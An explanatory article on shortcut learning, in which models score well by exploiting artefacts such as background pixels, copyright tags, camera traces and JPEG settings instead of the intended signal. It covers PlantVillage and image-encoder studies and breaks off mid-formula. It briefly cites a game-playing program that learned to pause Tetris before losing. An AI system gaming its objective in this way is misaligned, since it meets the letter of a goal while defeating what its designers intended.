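# Machine-learning results caused by pixel, label and sampling artefacts, and how randomised data collection guards against them

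## How a model can score well without learning its task

Machine learning is a way of making a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. One common type of program made this way is a classifier, which takes an input such as a photograph and returns one answer from a fixed list. The correct answer for an item is its label, such as "horse" or "no horse". Developers fit the classifier to one collection of labelled items, the training set, and then run it on new items, the test set. Its accuracy is the share of test items it gets right. Accuracy is judged against the chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 50% with two equally frequent labels and 2.5% with forty.

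Researchers usually shuffle their data and set aside a part, perhaps a fifth, as the test set. This random split guards well against memorisation, because a classifier that has only stored its training items has no basis for labelling new ones. It does not guard against artefacts, which are regularities in the data that come from how people made, labelled or collected them rather than from the thing under study. Suppose every photograph of a diseased leaf came from one camera and every photograph of a healthy leaf from another. Traces of the camera would then predict the label as well in the test set as in the training set. A classifier that picks up those traces will score close to 100% without learning anything about leaves. The camera trace is then a shortcut, meaning an artefact or other unintended cue that a model uses to predict the label.

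### Signal and nuisance

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, write each image as a pair (S, N). S is the signal, the content that the task is about. N is the nuisance part, everything else in the pixels, such as traces of compression or of the image's original size. Nuisance variables are properties that should be irrelevant to the task, such as camera, date and site, and they affect the image through N. Saleknia and Sabokrou use the pair for the task of guessing which dataset an image came from, but it works for any label.

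When the classes are equally frequent, the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the data as collected uses both parts, s and n, and picks the class under which that combination is most probable. Statisticians call this the Bayes-optimal classifier. The people who commissioned the model usually want one that picks the class under which s alone is most probable. But ignoring N can never raise accuracy on data of this kind, and it lowers accuracy whenever N would have changed the best guess. Training favours whatever predicts the labels, and nothing in a set of images and labels shows which part the model is meant to use.

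A small example shows how far apart the two classifiers can end up. Take two equally frequent classes. S points to the correct class 75% of the time and N 90% of the time, and once the label is fixed, whether S is right has no bearing on whether N is right. Multiplying the probabilities gives four kinds of image:

| S points to | N points to | Share of images as collected | Share once N is random |
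|---|---|---|---|
| correct class | correct class | 67.5% | 37.5% |
| correct class | wrong class | 7.5% | 37.5% |
| wrong class | correct class | 22.5% | 12.5% |
| wrong class | wrong class | 2.5% | 12.5% |

In 70% of the collected images S and N agree, and their common answer is right about 96% of the time (67.5 out of 70). In the other 30% they disagree, and N is right three times out of four (22.5 out of 30). The best rule therefore follows N whenever they disagree, and scores 67.5 + 22.5 = 90%. The odds of being right are 3 to 1 for S and 9 to 1 for N, so N's answer is the more likely one when they disagree. The classifier uses S only to set its confidence, which is 96% when S agrees with N and 75% when it doesn't. If the signal were clearer in some photographs than in others, the best rule would follow S wherever its odds were better than 9 to 1, so a real classifier will often use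 both to choose its answers.

With a random split, the measured accuracy is 90%. A competing model that uses only S gets 67.5 + 7.5 = 75%, which puts it fifteen points behind on a leaderboard.

If N is assigned at random, it no longer has anything to do with the label, and the last column of the table applies. The winner is then right on 37.5 + 12.5 = 50% of images, which is no better than chance, while the rival is still right on 75%. The winner does even worse on images where S and N disagree, which now make up half the total. It is right on only a quarter of these, though its confidence is still 75%.

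The example assumes that training finds the best possible rule. Real training often doesn't, and its tendencies can make the problem worse. In their survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) say that models drift towards shortcuts because these are often easier to learn and less noisy than the signal. Ease of learning can be enough on its own. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. Shape, location or a count of white pixels could each have separated the classes, since the moons were smaller. The network learned location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but could only guess when stars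 and moons could appear anywhere. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have used this shortcut, so the choice of cue depends on the model as well as on the data.

### Splitting at random and collecting at random

Randomised collection is very different from a random split, which divides data into training and test sets after they have been collected. In randomised collection, researchers randomly assign the order, device, place or processing of each item, so that these are independent of its label.

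Picture a photographer who shoots all the healthy plants on Monday and all the diseased ones on Tuesday. Label and day are now confounded: they vary together, so success at predicting the day can pass for success at predicting the disease. Shuffling the pictures on Wednesday puts Monday's light and Tuesday's light into both the training and the test set, in the same proportions and with the same tie to the label. Had the photographer drawn lots for which plant to shoot next, each day would have held a mixture of both classes and the light would have said little about the disease. (Doing this properly takes some planning and a check afterwards.)

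Collecting more data in the same way does not help either. In the 75/90 example, a test on 1,000 images estimates the 90% figure to within about two percentage points, and a test on 100,000 images estimates the same figure to within about 0.2 points. A larger training set likewise only makes the model more likely to learn that N is the better cue.

Adding images in which N is random can help, because it lowers the overall reliability of N from 90% towards 50%. Once such images make up more than three eighths of the training set, N is right less than 75% of the time, so S becomes the better cue and the best rule uses S instead. On a test set from the original collection, the new model scores 75% where the old one scored 90%, so someone who checks only that test would think the added data had made the model worse. If some other feature distinguishes the added images from the original ones,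 the model can keep relying on N for images where N is still reliable.

Researchers have three main ways to look for trouble in data that they did not randomise.

A nuisance-only test trains a model on input with the intended signal removed, to see whether it still beats chance. Training on only eight background pixels from each plant photograph is one such test. In the 75/90 example, the model would score 90%, against a chance level of 50%. That would prove that a shortcut is available, but not that a model trained on whole images uses it. A score at chance level rules out shortcuts only in the part of the input that the test kept.

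A grouped split puts all items from one source, such as a patient, batch or session, in either the training set or the test set. It can expose a model that has learned to recognise individual patients, but not one that relies on an artefact present in every group, for instance if every hospital uses its portable scanner for the sickest patients. It also fails when each class came from a single source, as when the photographer shot one class on Monday and the other on Tuesday, because one side of the split then has no examples of one class.

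A held-out collection is a test set gathered separately from the training data, at another site or time or by another procedure. Of these checks, only this one can expose an artefact nobody has thought of. How much it exposes depends on what the second team did differently, since a team that copies the first procedure may copy the artefact too.

### A horse, some horse photographs and a tank

The best-documented early case is a horse named Hans, which a schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, was showing in Berlin in 1904. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and an official commission found no trickery. *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst's 1907 account, describes how he tested whether Hans was responding to the numbers or to the questioner. Pfungst showed Hans cards with numbers on them. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of the 42 trials in which the questioner knew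 it, but in only 8% of the 49 trials in which nobody present did. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so a tired or unsettled horse could not explain the gap. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. The cue was a tiny upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it when the taps reached the right number.

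Pfungst's first blinders for Hans were too small. Hans got 24% right in the 25 trials where he certainly could not see the questioner, and 72% right in another 39 where he might have peeked. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as blind ones. On that count, Hans got about 53% right without seeing the questioner, and seems not to have needed his eyes at all. Partly removing a nuisance cue can be worse than leaving it alone, because the result looks like evidence that the cue was never used.

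PASCAL VOC 2007 was a standard benchmark of 9,963 Flickr photographs in twenty object classes. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag near the bottom edge, in both the training and test sets, so a model could classify those pictures correctly by detecting the tag instead of the horse. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the benchmark's organisers and participants overlooked the tag for many years.

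Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared a deep neural network with an older design, the Fisher vector classifier, which summarises small local patterns across an image. They measured average precision, which scores how well a model ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't. Over all twenty classes, the network scored 72.12% and the Fisher classifier 59.99%. The gap was wider on sheep, at 74.04% to 49.58%, but small on horses, at 81.60% to 80.45%. To find out why, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides a classifier's output among the pixels of the input and shows the shares as a heatmap.

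In the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures, the weight was concentrated on the tag. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report that the classifier no longer recognised a horse when they cut out the tag, and that it classified a picture of a sports car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto it. Removing the tag from the horse picture did not change the network's classification.

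Edits to single pictures prove that the tag can decide the classifier's answer, but they don't measure how much of the 80.45% score depends on it. The tag cannot account for the whole score, since four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. Many of those untagged pictures came from riding tournaments, and in these the classifier relied on the hurdles.

The network also used a shortcut to recognise aeroplanes. It accepted only square inputs, so the researchers had padded each picture by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all twenty classes by eye, and found it only after a program had sorted the heatmaps into clusters. Changing how they padded the pictures strongly affected the network's output.

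The tank story is better known than either horse story, but the evidence for it is much weaker. In the usual telling, the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network passes a test on photographs held back from the same batch but fails on new ones, and somebody notices that the tanks were photographed on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days. This would be a good example of a problem that a random split misses. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects several decades of retellings, shows that they disagree about the decade, the army, the weather, whether the photographs were taken from the air, and how the mistake was discovered. In one version, the cue is a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. The earliest printed version in the essay is a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called the story a "legend".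 Hubert Dreyfus repeated it in a book the same year without calling it that.

The computer scientist Edward Fredkin is a plausible source of the tank story. In an email reproduced in the post *machine learning and unintended consequences*, he wrote that it comes from him. At a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, someone had presented a network that detected tanks, and Fredkin stood up to suggest that it had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He does not say that anyone confirmed this.

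The project may have been Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall's work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s, on which they published a paper in 1964. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* points out that their processing removed absolute brightness, so if this was the work Fredkin heard about, it probably did not have the flaw he suspected. The story is best treated as folklore, because Jeff Kaufman adds in *Detecting Tanks* that even the early tellers thought it doubtful and that no participant has ever come forward to clarify what happened.

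The essay also argues that the danger is overrated today, because developers now deliberately vary the brightness of training images, and large image collections draw on so many photographers and cameras that no simple shortcut works across all the classes. Geirhos and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that shortcut opportunities rarely disappear with more data. The three-eighths calculation suggests where they differ, because variety helps to the extent that it weakens the link between N and the label. A million pictures from a thousand photographers will weaken that link for brightness, but not for a trace that every picture of one class acquired as it was added to the dataset.

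### Where artefacts get in

The filled-out aeroplane pictures contain an artefact in the pixel values, left by a step of recording or processing that affects the classes differently. Resizing can (and does) leave such artefacts too, as Saleknia and Sabokrou found that traces of an image's original size persist after all images are resized to the same dimensions. People rarely notice these artefacts by looking, so the artefacts can go undetected through years of inspection.

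A model can also score well by learning an unintended pattern in the labels, even if the inputs are faultless. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool at Amazon that learned from past human decisions about applicants and came to prefer men. Removing names from the résumés did not fix this, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. Testing it on new résumés would not have exposed the fault if the same people had supplied the labels, because preferring men would still have raised its score.

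The copyright tag got into the dataset through sampling, the choice of which items to include. The pictures that the organisers gathered from Flickr happened to include many horses and few cars that already had the tag. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish such sampling-induced correlations from world-induced ones, which would exist however carefully anyone sampled. For example, a water background is not an artefact in pictures of waterbirds, because they spend more time on water than landbirds do. A model meant to recognise the bird can still use the water as a shortcut. If the task were to classify birds by habitat, the model would be right to rely on the water rather than the beak.

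### One name for many failures

Before 2020, these problems had different names in different literatures. Geirhos and colleagues argue that dataset bias, learning under covariate shift, anti-causal learning, the Clever Hans effect and the tank legend are all instances of one phenomenon, which they call shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a rule that passes a random-split test but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set. An overfitted rule fits the training data but fails the random-split test, while the intended solution passes both tests.

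"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" extends the idea of a shortcut well beyond image classifiers. Its examples include a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game before losing, and a student who passes a multiple-choice exam by rote. Another example is rats that seemed to tell the colours of maze walls apart but were smelling the paint, although that story rests on a personal communication, not a published experiment. The paper recommends crediting a model with a higher ability only after ruling out a shortcut that would explain its score equally well.

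The paper mostly argues for a way to sort known results, and uses the stars and moons as a small demonstration of its own. Steinmann and colleagues accept the core of the definition but find it too coarse, and they add an account of where the unintended cue came from. Another weakness is that "data that differ systematically" can differ in many ways. A test set that varies the size of the stars and moons exposes a model that counts white pixels, but not one that relies on location.

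## Plant disease photographs: predicting the class from eight background pixels

PlantVillage is a real counterpart to the earlier example of diseased and healthy leaves. David Hughes and Marcel Salathé released this free collection of 54,305 photographs in 2015. Each photograph shows a single leaf, and the 38 classes, such as "tomato, late blight" or "peach, healthy", cover 14 crops. According to *A Survey of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the collectors picked the leaves, laid them on a grey or black sheet and photographed them with one model of Sony compact camera in strong sun, cloud and shade. *Lightweight frequency-aware hybrid vision transformer for fine-grained plant disease recognition* reports that they also turned many of the leaves and photographed them again, so the collection often has several pictures of the same leaf.

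The plain sheet keeps soil, weeds and neighbouring leaves out of the picture, but the weather still affects how both the sheet and the leaf look.

Models usually score above 98% on PlantVillage. Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, reached 99.35% with a convolutional network, and 98.21% when they trained it on a fifth of the photographs. They split the data more carefully than most. For the 41,112 photographs whose leaf they could identify, they kept all the pictures of one leaf in either the training set or the test set.

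They then gathered two sets of photographs from online sources, one of 121 and one of 119, and their best networks classified 31.40% and 31.69% of them correctly. With so few photographs, each figure could be off by about eight points, but the fall from 99% is much larger than that. Random guessing among 38 classes would get 2.6% right, so the networks had learned something that carried over to new pictures.

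Mohanty and colleagues concluded that more, and more varied, data would be enough to raise the accuracy substantially. In *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, Noyan (2022) suspected instead that the problem came from differences in how the collectors had photographed each class, which more photographs of the same kind would not remove.

### Eight pixels and a random forest

To test this, Noyan kept only eight of the 65,536 pixels in each 256 × 256 photograph. These were the four corners and the midpoints of the four sides, which normally show only the sheet. This is a nuisance-only test, because a plant pathologist could learn nothing about a disease from those pixels.

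The classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Noyan used the standard software's default settings, trained the forest on a random 80% of the photographs and tested it on the other 20%. It correctly identified both crop and disease in 49.0% of the test photographs.

Noyan compares this with the 2.6% expected from guessing, but that figure assumes that the 38 classes, which differ in size, are equally frequent. *Improving plant disease classification by adaptive minimal ensembling* lists 5,090 photographs of healthy soybean leaves, so always predicting "soybean, healthy" would be right about 9.4% of the time, which is still only a fifth of the forest's accuracy.

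As a control, Noyan took the same eight pixels from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the forest scored 11.7%, where guessing gives 10%. This shows that the procedure doesn't produce high scores by itself. But the control is easy to pass, because MNIST digits sit in the middle of a uniform background and the eight pixels are practically the same in every image, whatever the digit. Photographs taken in random order would have been a harder comparison, because their backgrounds would vary without being tied to the class.

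Repeated photographs of the same leaf probably inflate the 49.0%. Noyan split the collection at random without grouping pictures by leaf, and consecutive pictures of a leaf have much the same sheet and light. The forest may sometimes have matched a test photograph to a training photograph of the same leaf. A split grouped by leaf would show how often this happened, but it is unlikely to remove the whole effect, since different leaves from the same session also share a sheet and light. Noyan also gives reasons why the figure could be too low: the forest used only a tiny part of the background, and nobody tuned it.

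Noyan attributes the result to capture bias, meaning differences between classes that come from the camera, the light or the habits of whoever took the pictures. Background bias instead comes from a real association between a subject and its surroundings, like that between waterbirds and water, and photographing leaves against a plain sheet rules it out. Capture bias can remain even with a plain sheet, and it affects the pixels of the leaf as well as the background.

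### Cutting out the background, and adding field photographs

Mohanty and colleagues had worried about the background, so they wrote a script that cut each leaf out of its picture and corrected colour casts, which they found to be "very strong in some of the subsets". A network trained and tested on the cut-out leaves scored 99.24%, about 0.1 percentage points below the network that used whole pictures.

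So a network can classify the leaves without the sheet behind them. But if the photographs of one class are slightly out of focus, the leaves will still be slightly blurred after they are cut out. Differences in exposure and traces left by the camera also remain in the leaf pixels.

Noyan tried to measure this with blur, calculating one number per photograph for the whole picture, one for the leaf alone and one for the background alone. Random forests trained separately on each number predicted the class with an accuracy of 11.7% for the whole picture, 10.0% for the leaf and 10.8% for the background. Noyan takes this to mean that the cut-out leaf holds about as much of the artefact as the whole picture.

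These numbers are weak evidence. They look impressive beside 2.6%, but not beside the 9.4% that comes from always answering "soybean, healthy". But a forest with default settings may not always give the same answer when its input is useless, so its true chance level could be well under 9.4%. Training the same forest on shuffled labels would have measured that level. Noyan's reasoning is stronger than the experiment, because light and focus affect both a leaf and the sheet beneath it, whatever the forest scored.

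Another remedy is to add photographs taken in the field. Konstantinos Ferentinos did this in 2018, with 58 classes and a reported accuracy of 99.53%. Noyan counted from the published description that 18 classes had only field photographs, 28 had only laboratory photographs, and just 12 had both.

A model can easily distinguish a cluttered field photograph from a leaf on a plain sheet, which lets it rule out 28 classes for every field photograph and 18 for every laboratory one. This helps most when two diseases look alike but were photographed in different settings, since the model can separate them without using the spots. In the 75/90 example, the added images helped because N was random in them. Here, 46 of the 58 classes appear in only one setting, so the added images created a new artefact. How much this artefact contributed to the 99.53% is unknown because the dataset is not public.

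### Corners of other photographs

Other image collections have the same problem as PlantVillage. Erukude (2024) cut a 20×20-pixel square from the top left corner of every image in six collections and trained VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014, on those squares alone. The work, *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, is a master's thesis that was released as a preprint in 2025.

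| Collection | Whole image | Corner only | Even guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (web photographs, 10 classes) | 59% | 17% | 10% |
| Natural images (7 classes) | 85% | 27.6% | 14.3% |
| CT scans of lungs (4 classes) | 70% | 44% | 25% |
| COIL-20 (objects on a turntable, 20 classes) | 100% | 27.8% | 5% |
| Yale Faces (15 people) | 70% | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| Caltech 20 (mixed sources, 20 classes) | 36.6% | 12.7% | 5% |

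Erukude writes that the corners did at least twice as well as guessing on every collection, but in the table the ratio is between 1.7 and 1.9 for the first three.

The strongest result is for COIL-20. Its makers put each of twenty objects on a turntable in front of a fixed camera and photographed it every five degrees, giving 72 pictures per object under nearly the same conditions. The network classified about 39 of the 140 test corners correctly, compared with seven expected from guessing. For Yale Faces, it classified 16 of 90 correctly, compared with six expected from guessing.

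The 17% for Imagenette is harder to interpret. Turntable photographs have no context, but the corner of a web photograph often contains sky, grass or a wall, and these go with some objects more than others. A network that uses sky to recognise a parachute, or water to recognise a waterbird, is relying on context. Erukude acknowledges that corner crops can't separate context from artefacts.

### A background that gave nothing away

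A dataset collected one class at a time can still pass the test. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, photographed more than three million small objects, mostly foods, as they fell through an industrial sorting machine past a camera and a blue backlight. They recorded one class, cleaned the machine and moved on to the next. This helps prevent objects of one class from being recorded as another, but it also ties every class to its own recording session, as the photographer in the earlier example tied healthy plants to Monday. To keep the sessions alike, they checked the camera and lamps against a white reference target.

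A test with seven almond classes checked for leftover differences. A ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network, scored 95.60% after training on whole pictures. The same network scored 13.97% when the almonds were covered with plain blue. A new network trained only on the covered pictures scored 18.81%.

The 18.81% score probably doesn't show that the background contains a clue, even though guessing among seven equally frequent classes would give only 14.3%. The second network scored exactly 18.81% whether the test pictures were whole, had the almonds covered, or had the background replaced. The simplest explanation is that it gave the same answer for every picture, and 18.81% of the test pictures belong to that class. Two networks trained on visible almonds both scored exactly 13.97% when the almonds were covered, as they would if both always chose the same, slightly rarer class. Krumpl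 and colleagues had to weight the rare classes more heavily in training, so the classes are unequal in size. If this explanation is correct, always choosing the most common class would score at least 18.81%, and no network did better than that using the background alone.

I̶t is still possible that the second network failed to train, and did not merely find nothing to learn.

The error that training is meant to reduce stayed at the level of guessing, which fits either explanation, and a simple model such as Noyan's forest would have been a useful second check. Because the test covers the almonds, it also cannot detect artefacts in how they were lit. White lamps light them from the front, so if those lamps had dimmed between two classes, the almonds would have become darker while the blue background stayed the same. The white target guards against that.

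### Is the clue used?

Like any nuisance-only test, Noyan's shows only that the background can help predict the class. The 99.24% on cut-out leaves shows that a network can also succeed without the background. To find out what a network trained on whole photographs uses, researchers have to test that network.

Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, ran a similar test on a part of PlantVillage with 15 classes and 20,638 photographs. Their network scored 98.97% on whole photographs, 96.62% on leaves against a black background and 23.58% on backgrounds with the leaf removed. Guessing uniformly among the classes would score 6.7%, but always naming the largest class, which has 3,209 photographs, would score about 15.5%. The network's score on backgrounds alone was about eight points higher than that.

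This apparently reassuring result comes from a retrained network. Molhi and colleagues first trained the network on whole photographs, and it scored 99.13%. They then retrained it on a mixture of whole photographs, cut-out leaves and leaves on random noise, so that it would stop relying on the background. They report the three-way comparison only for the retrained network, so it can't show how much the original network used the background or whether the retraining changed anything.

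Their background pictures were also flawed. They point out that removing the leaf left a hole with the leaf's outline, which helps to identify the crop. They also found the leaves by colour, which they say can work poorly on leaves that are not green or are badly discoloured, so some diseased tissue may have stayed in the background. Noyan's border pixels largely avoid both problems.

Molhi and colleagues subtract the background-only score (23.58%) from the full-image score (98.97%) and divide the result by the full-image score. They interpret the answer, 0.762, as the share of the network's predictive ability that comes from the leaf, which leaves about 24% for the background. But the same calculation with the leaf-only score leaves only 2.4% for the background. The two estimates differ because the leaf and the background can both indicate the right class in the same photograph, and then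 there is no single way to divide the predictive ability between them.

A better test would put a PlantVillage leaf from one class on a background sheet from another and check which class the network predicts. In the 75/90 example, only the images in which S and N disagreed showed which one the classifier followed. Neither Noyan nor Molhi and colleagues ran such a test. It is well established that the sheet carries information about the class, but nobody has yet measured how much ordinary PlantVillage models depend on it.

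### PlantVillage scores in 2026

Researchers still use PlantVillage despite Noyan's warning. Molhi and colleagues cite a 2024 review in which 67 of 160 studies used it. They present their own work as the first measurement of background bias in plant disease recognition, although Noyan's came four years earlier. New papers still report scores close to 99%, though some now add a test on field photographs.

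Ho-Lam and Nguyen (2026), in *TinyCNN*, trained three networks that scored between 98.88% and 99.77% on PlantVillage. They then tested the networks on 252 pictures from PlantDoc, a collection of field photographs with cluttered backgrounds and uneven light. The best network fell to 28.57% and the smallest to 13.10%. Ruling out the classes that PlantDoc lacks raised the scores by only three or four percentage points.

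To explain the fall, Ho-Lam and Nguyen made heatmaps of the image regions that contributed most to each prediction. In every example they show, more than 80% of the weight lay outside the leaf, even when the prediction was correct. They take this as a sign of shortcut learning, but call the measure qualitative because it depends on how one outlines the leaf. The heatmaps also come from field photographs, with cluttered backgrounds that were absent from the training data, so they may not show which regions the networks used when the leaf lay on a plain sheet.

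Scores may also fall on field photographs because those photographs are harder to classify. *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (Nalwanga, Bunda and colleagues, 2026) helps to judge this because it also reports models trained on PlantDoc. Its scores are F1, which counts both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the classes. The better PlantVillage model scored 99.07% on PlantVillage and 12.88% on PlantDoc, while the same design trained on PlantDoc scored 58.09% there. So even a model trained on this kind of picture was far from 99%, although it had only about 2,000 of them to learn from. The remaining gap, from 58% down to 13%, comes from training on one collection and testing on the other. Shortcuts could account for much of it, but so could symptoms that look different on a living plant. The PlantVillage model's F1 for naming the crop also fell, from 99.67% to 24.11%.

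Nalwanga and colleagues also pooled PlantVillage, PlantDoc and four other collections, which raised the disease score on PlantDoc from 12.88% to 39.64%. They credit the diversity of the data, but the pool included PlantDoc's own training pictures, and the model trained on those alone scored higher, at 58.09%. The pooled model had more classes to choose from, which may explain some of the difference, and PlantDoc made up only about 1.5% of the pool. Still, the result gives little support to Mohanty and colleagues' hope that more varied data would be enough.

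A PlantVillage model can still perform well outside the laboratory. *Detection of Potato Plant Leaf Diseases using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) reports 98.66% on PlantVillage and 90.28% on 247 field photographs with varied light and backgrounds. The 98.66% needs some caution because the test set has at least 216 pictures in each of its three classes, yet PlantVillage has only 152 photographs of healthy potato leaves. Some of the test pictures must therefore be altered copies or come from elsewhere. This problem doesn't affect the field result.

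The potato model had an easier task, with one crop and three possible answers. Mohanty and colleagues found that narrowing the choice helps. When they gave their network the name of the crop, its accuracy on their first set of outside photographs rose to 47.8%, though the accuracy expected from guessing also rose, to 22.5%. That is still far below 90.28%, so the smaller number of answers probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The potato photographs may also have resembled PlantVillage more closely than pictures from a web search.

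## Image encoders: compression and camera traces as class cues

Photographs from the web vary more in their cameras and processing than those in PlantVillage. They come from thousands of cameras, and each website that hosts them compresses, resizes and sharpens them in its own way. Each step alters the pixels, usually too slightly to see. If the steps vary with the subject of the picture, a model can use the traces they leave as a shortcut for identifying it.

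### What processing and cameras leave in the pixels

JPEG, the usual file format for photographs, saves space by discarding fine detail. It splits the picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds each pattern's strength. A quality setting of up to 100 controls the rounding. Lower settings erase more of the fine patterns, which smooths textures and leaves faint seams along the 8×8 grid. Another setting, chroma subsampling, controls how much colour detail the file keeps. The 4:2:0 mode keeps one colour value for every four pixels, which smears colours slightly across edges, while 4:4:4 keeps one for every pixel.

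Sharpening exaggerates the difference between a picture and a blurred copy of it, so edges gain thin light and dark rims. Resizing calculates each new pixel from several old ones, which creates a regular pattern of similarity between neighbouring pixels. This pattern depends on the change in size and the formula used (the interpolation method).

Cameras also leave traces in their pictures. The lens bends straight lines and can leave coloured fringes, the sensor's pixels differ slightly in their sensitivity to light, and the software sharpens and compresses the image. Jackson, Bonner and colleagues (2020), in *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task*, tested what happens when such traces correlate with the label. They collected 3,090 photographs of the batch codes printed under shampoo bottles from two manufacturers. The codes differ so little that even trained experts find them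 hard to tell apart. Four people took the pictures with five phones, in one room with controlled lighting. With each phone, each person took as many pictures of one manufacturer's codes as of the other's. ResNet34, a common convolutional network, learned to identify the manufacturer with 97.4% accuracy.

Jackson and colleagues then trained the network on two smaller training sets, each with four of the ten combinations of phone and manufacturer. The first had iPhone and Samsung pictures of both manufacturers, and the network still scored 95.7% on a test set from all five phones. The second had iPhone and Samsung pictures of one manufacturer and Huawei and Redmi pictures of the other. The network then scored 50.5%, against a chance level of 50%, and attributed every iPhone and Samsung picture in the test set to the first manufacturer. Because both training sets had the same number of combinations,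 a shortage of pictures can't explain the difference.

The same network could identify the phone almost perfectly, and it learned to do this faster than it learned to identify the manufacturer. Its accuracy was still 99.2% after random changes to hue, saturation, contrast and brightness, so it didn't need the phones' colour balance. It did equally well when trained on the left halves of the pictures and tested on the right halves. This makes the sensor's fixed noise an unlikely cue, because that noise varies across the sensor. By elimination, Jackson and colleagues concluded that the phones' image processing was the most likely source, but they consider the question open.

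### Reading the settings from an encoder

An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into an embedding, a list of typically a few hundred to two thousand numbers. Pictures with similar content should get similar embeddings, so developers can train one encoder on a huge collection, freeze it, and build many classifiers and search tools on its output. These tools all inherit any sensitivity the encoder has to compression or camera traces.

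In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025), Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues examined 47 encoders. Of these, 24 were vision-language encoders, such as OpenAI's CLIP, which learn by matching pictures to captions. Another 11 were supervised encoders, trained to name the object classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs. The remaining 12 were self-supervised encoders, such as Meta's DINO, which learn without captions or labels, mostly by giving similar embeddings to altered copies of the same picture.

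To test for traces of processing, the researchers processed every ImageNet training picture with a randomly chosen setting, so the objects in a picture could not reveal its setting. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the frozen embedding. A linear classifier only adds up weighted numbers, so it can succeed only if the encoder has already made the setting easy to read.

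The tests covered six JPEG settings, three sharpening strengths, three sizes and four interpolation methods, so chance accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 33.3%. Some vision-language encoders exceeded 80% accuracy for JPEG, sharpening and resizing. The interpolation method was the hardest to identify, but the best encoders still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. Self-supervised encoders generally scored lowest.

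Researchers cannot randomise which camera took an existing photograph. To study camera settings, Ramos and colleagues therefore collected 356,459 Flickr photographs whose files record the settings, and kept each photographer's pictures on one side of the split. Subject matter could still reveal the settings, because people photograph birds with long lenses and a classifier that recognises a bird can guess the lens. So they masked the central 95% of every picture, which left too little for the encoders to recognise ImageNet objects.

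With only the outer frame of each picture visible, a linear classifier identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time using every vision-language encoder, and more than 30% using a few. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would give 11.1%. Accuracy was higher on uncovered pictures, as one would expect if subjects and cameras are correlated on Flickr. Covering the centre is a less convincing control for exposure time and aperture, since even a thin frame can show whether a scene was bright or dark.

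### When the trace conflicts with the object

An encoder might record a picture's compression setting without harming its users. To check, Ramos and colleagues classified each ImageNet test picture by a vote among the ten training pictures with the closest embeddings, and varied how the training pictures were compressed. In one setup, only training pictures of the correct class shared the test picture's setting, so matching settings favoured the right answer. In the opposite setup, all the wrong classes shared the test picture's setting and the correct class did not.

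Switching between these setups considerably changed the accuracy of many encoders. JPEG compression had the largest effect, sharpening and resizing had smaller ones, and interpolation mostly had a negligible one. Vision-language encoders were affected most and self-supervised ones least. These extreme setups need a new training set for each test picture, and Ramos and colleagues call them corner cases.

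A milder arrangement, in which each training picture had a random compression setting, is more informative about ordinary data. Accuracy was usually only slightly below that of a baseline in which all pictures shared one setting. The encoders and their sensitivity were the same as before, but the setting was no longer linked to class, so most of the harm came from confounding and little from varied compression itself.

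Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given a query photograph, an encoder had to find its partner, taken with the other type of camera, among photographs of other scenes. When those other photographs came from the same type of camera as the partner, the best encoders ranked the partner first almost every time. Every encoder did worse when they came from the same type as the query, and a nearly perfect score could fall below 85%.

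### Tying compression to the class on purpose

Ramos and colleagues could not determine where the sensitivity came from, because large encoders are expensive to retrain and their training data are often private. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) proposed that encoders learn this sensitivity because compression and camera settings correlate with subject matter in the training data. They first measured this correlation in ImageNet.

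Their measure was Cramér's V, which describes how closely two sets of categories go together. It starts from a table that counts the images for every pair of class and compression setting. For each cell, one takes the difference between the actual count and the count expected if class and setting were unrelated, squares it, and divides by the expected count. The sum over all cells is χ² (chi-squared), and

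V = √( χ² / (n × (k − 1)) ),

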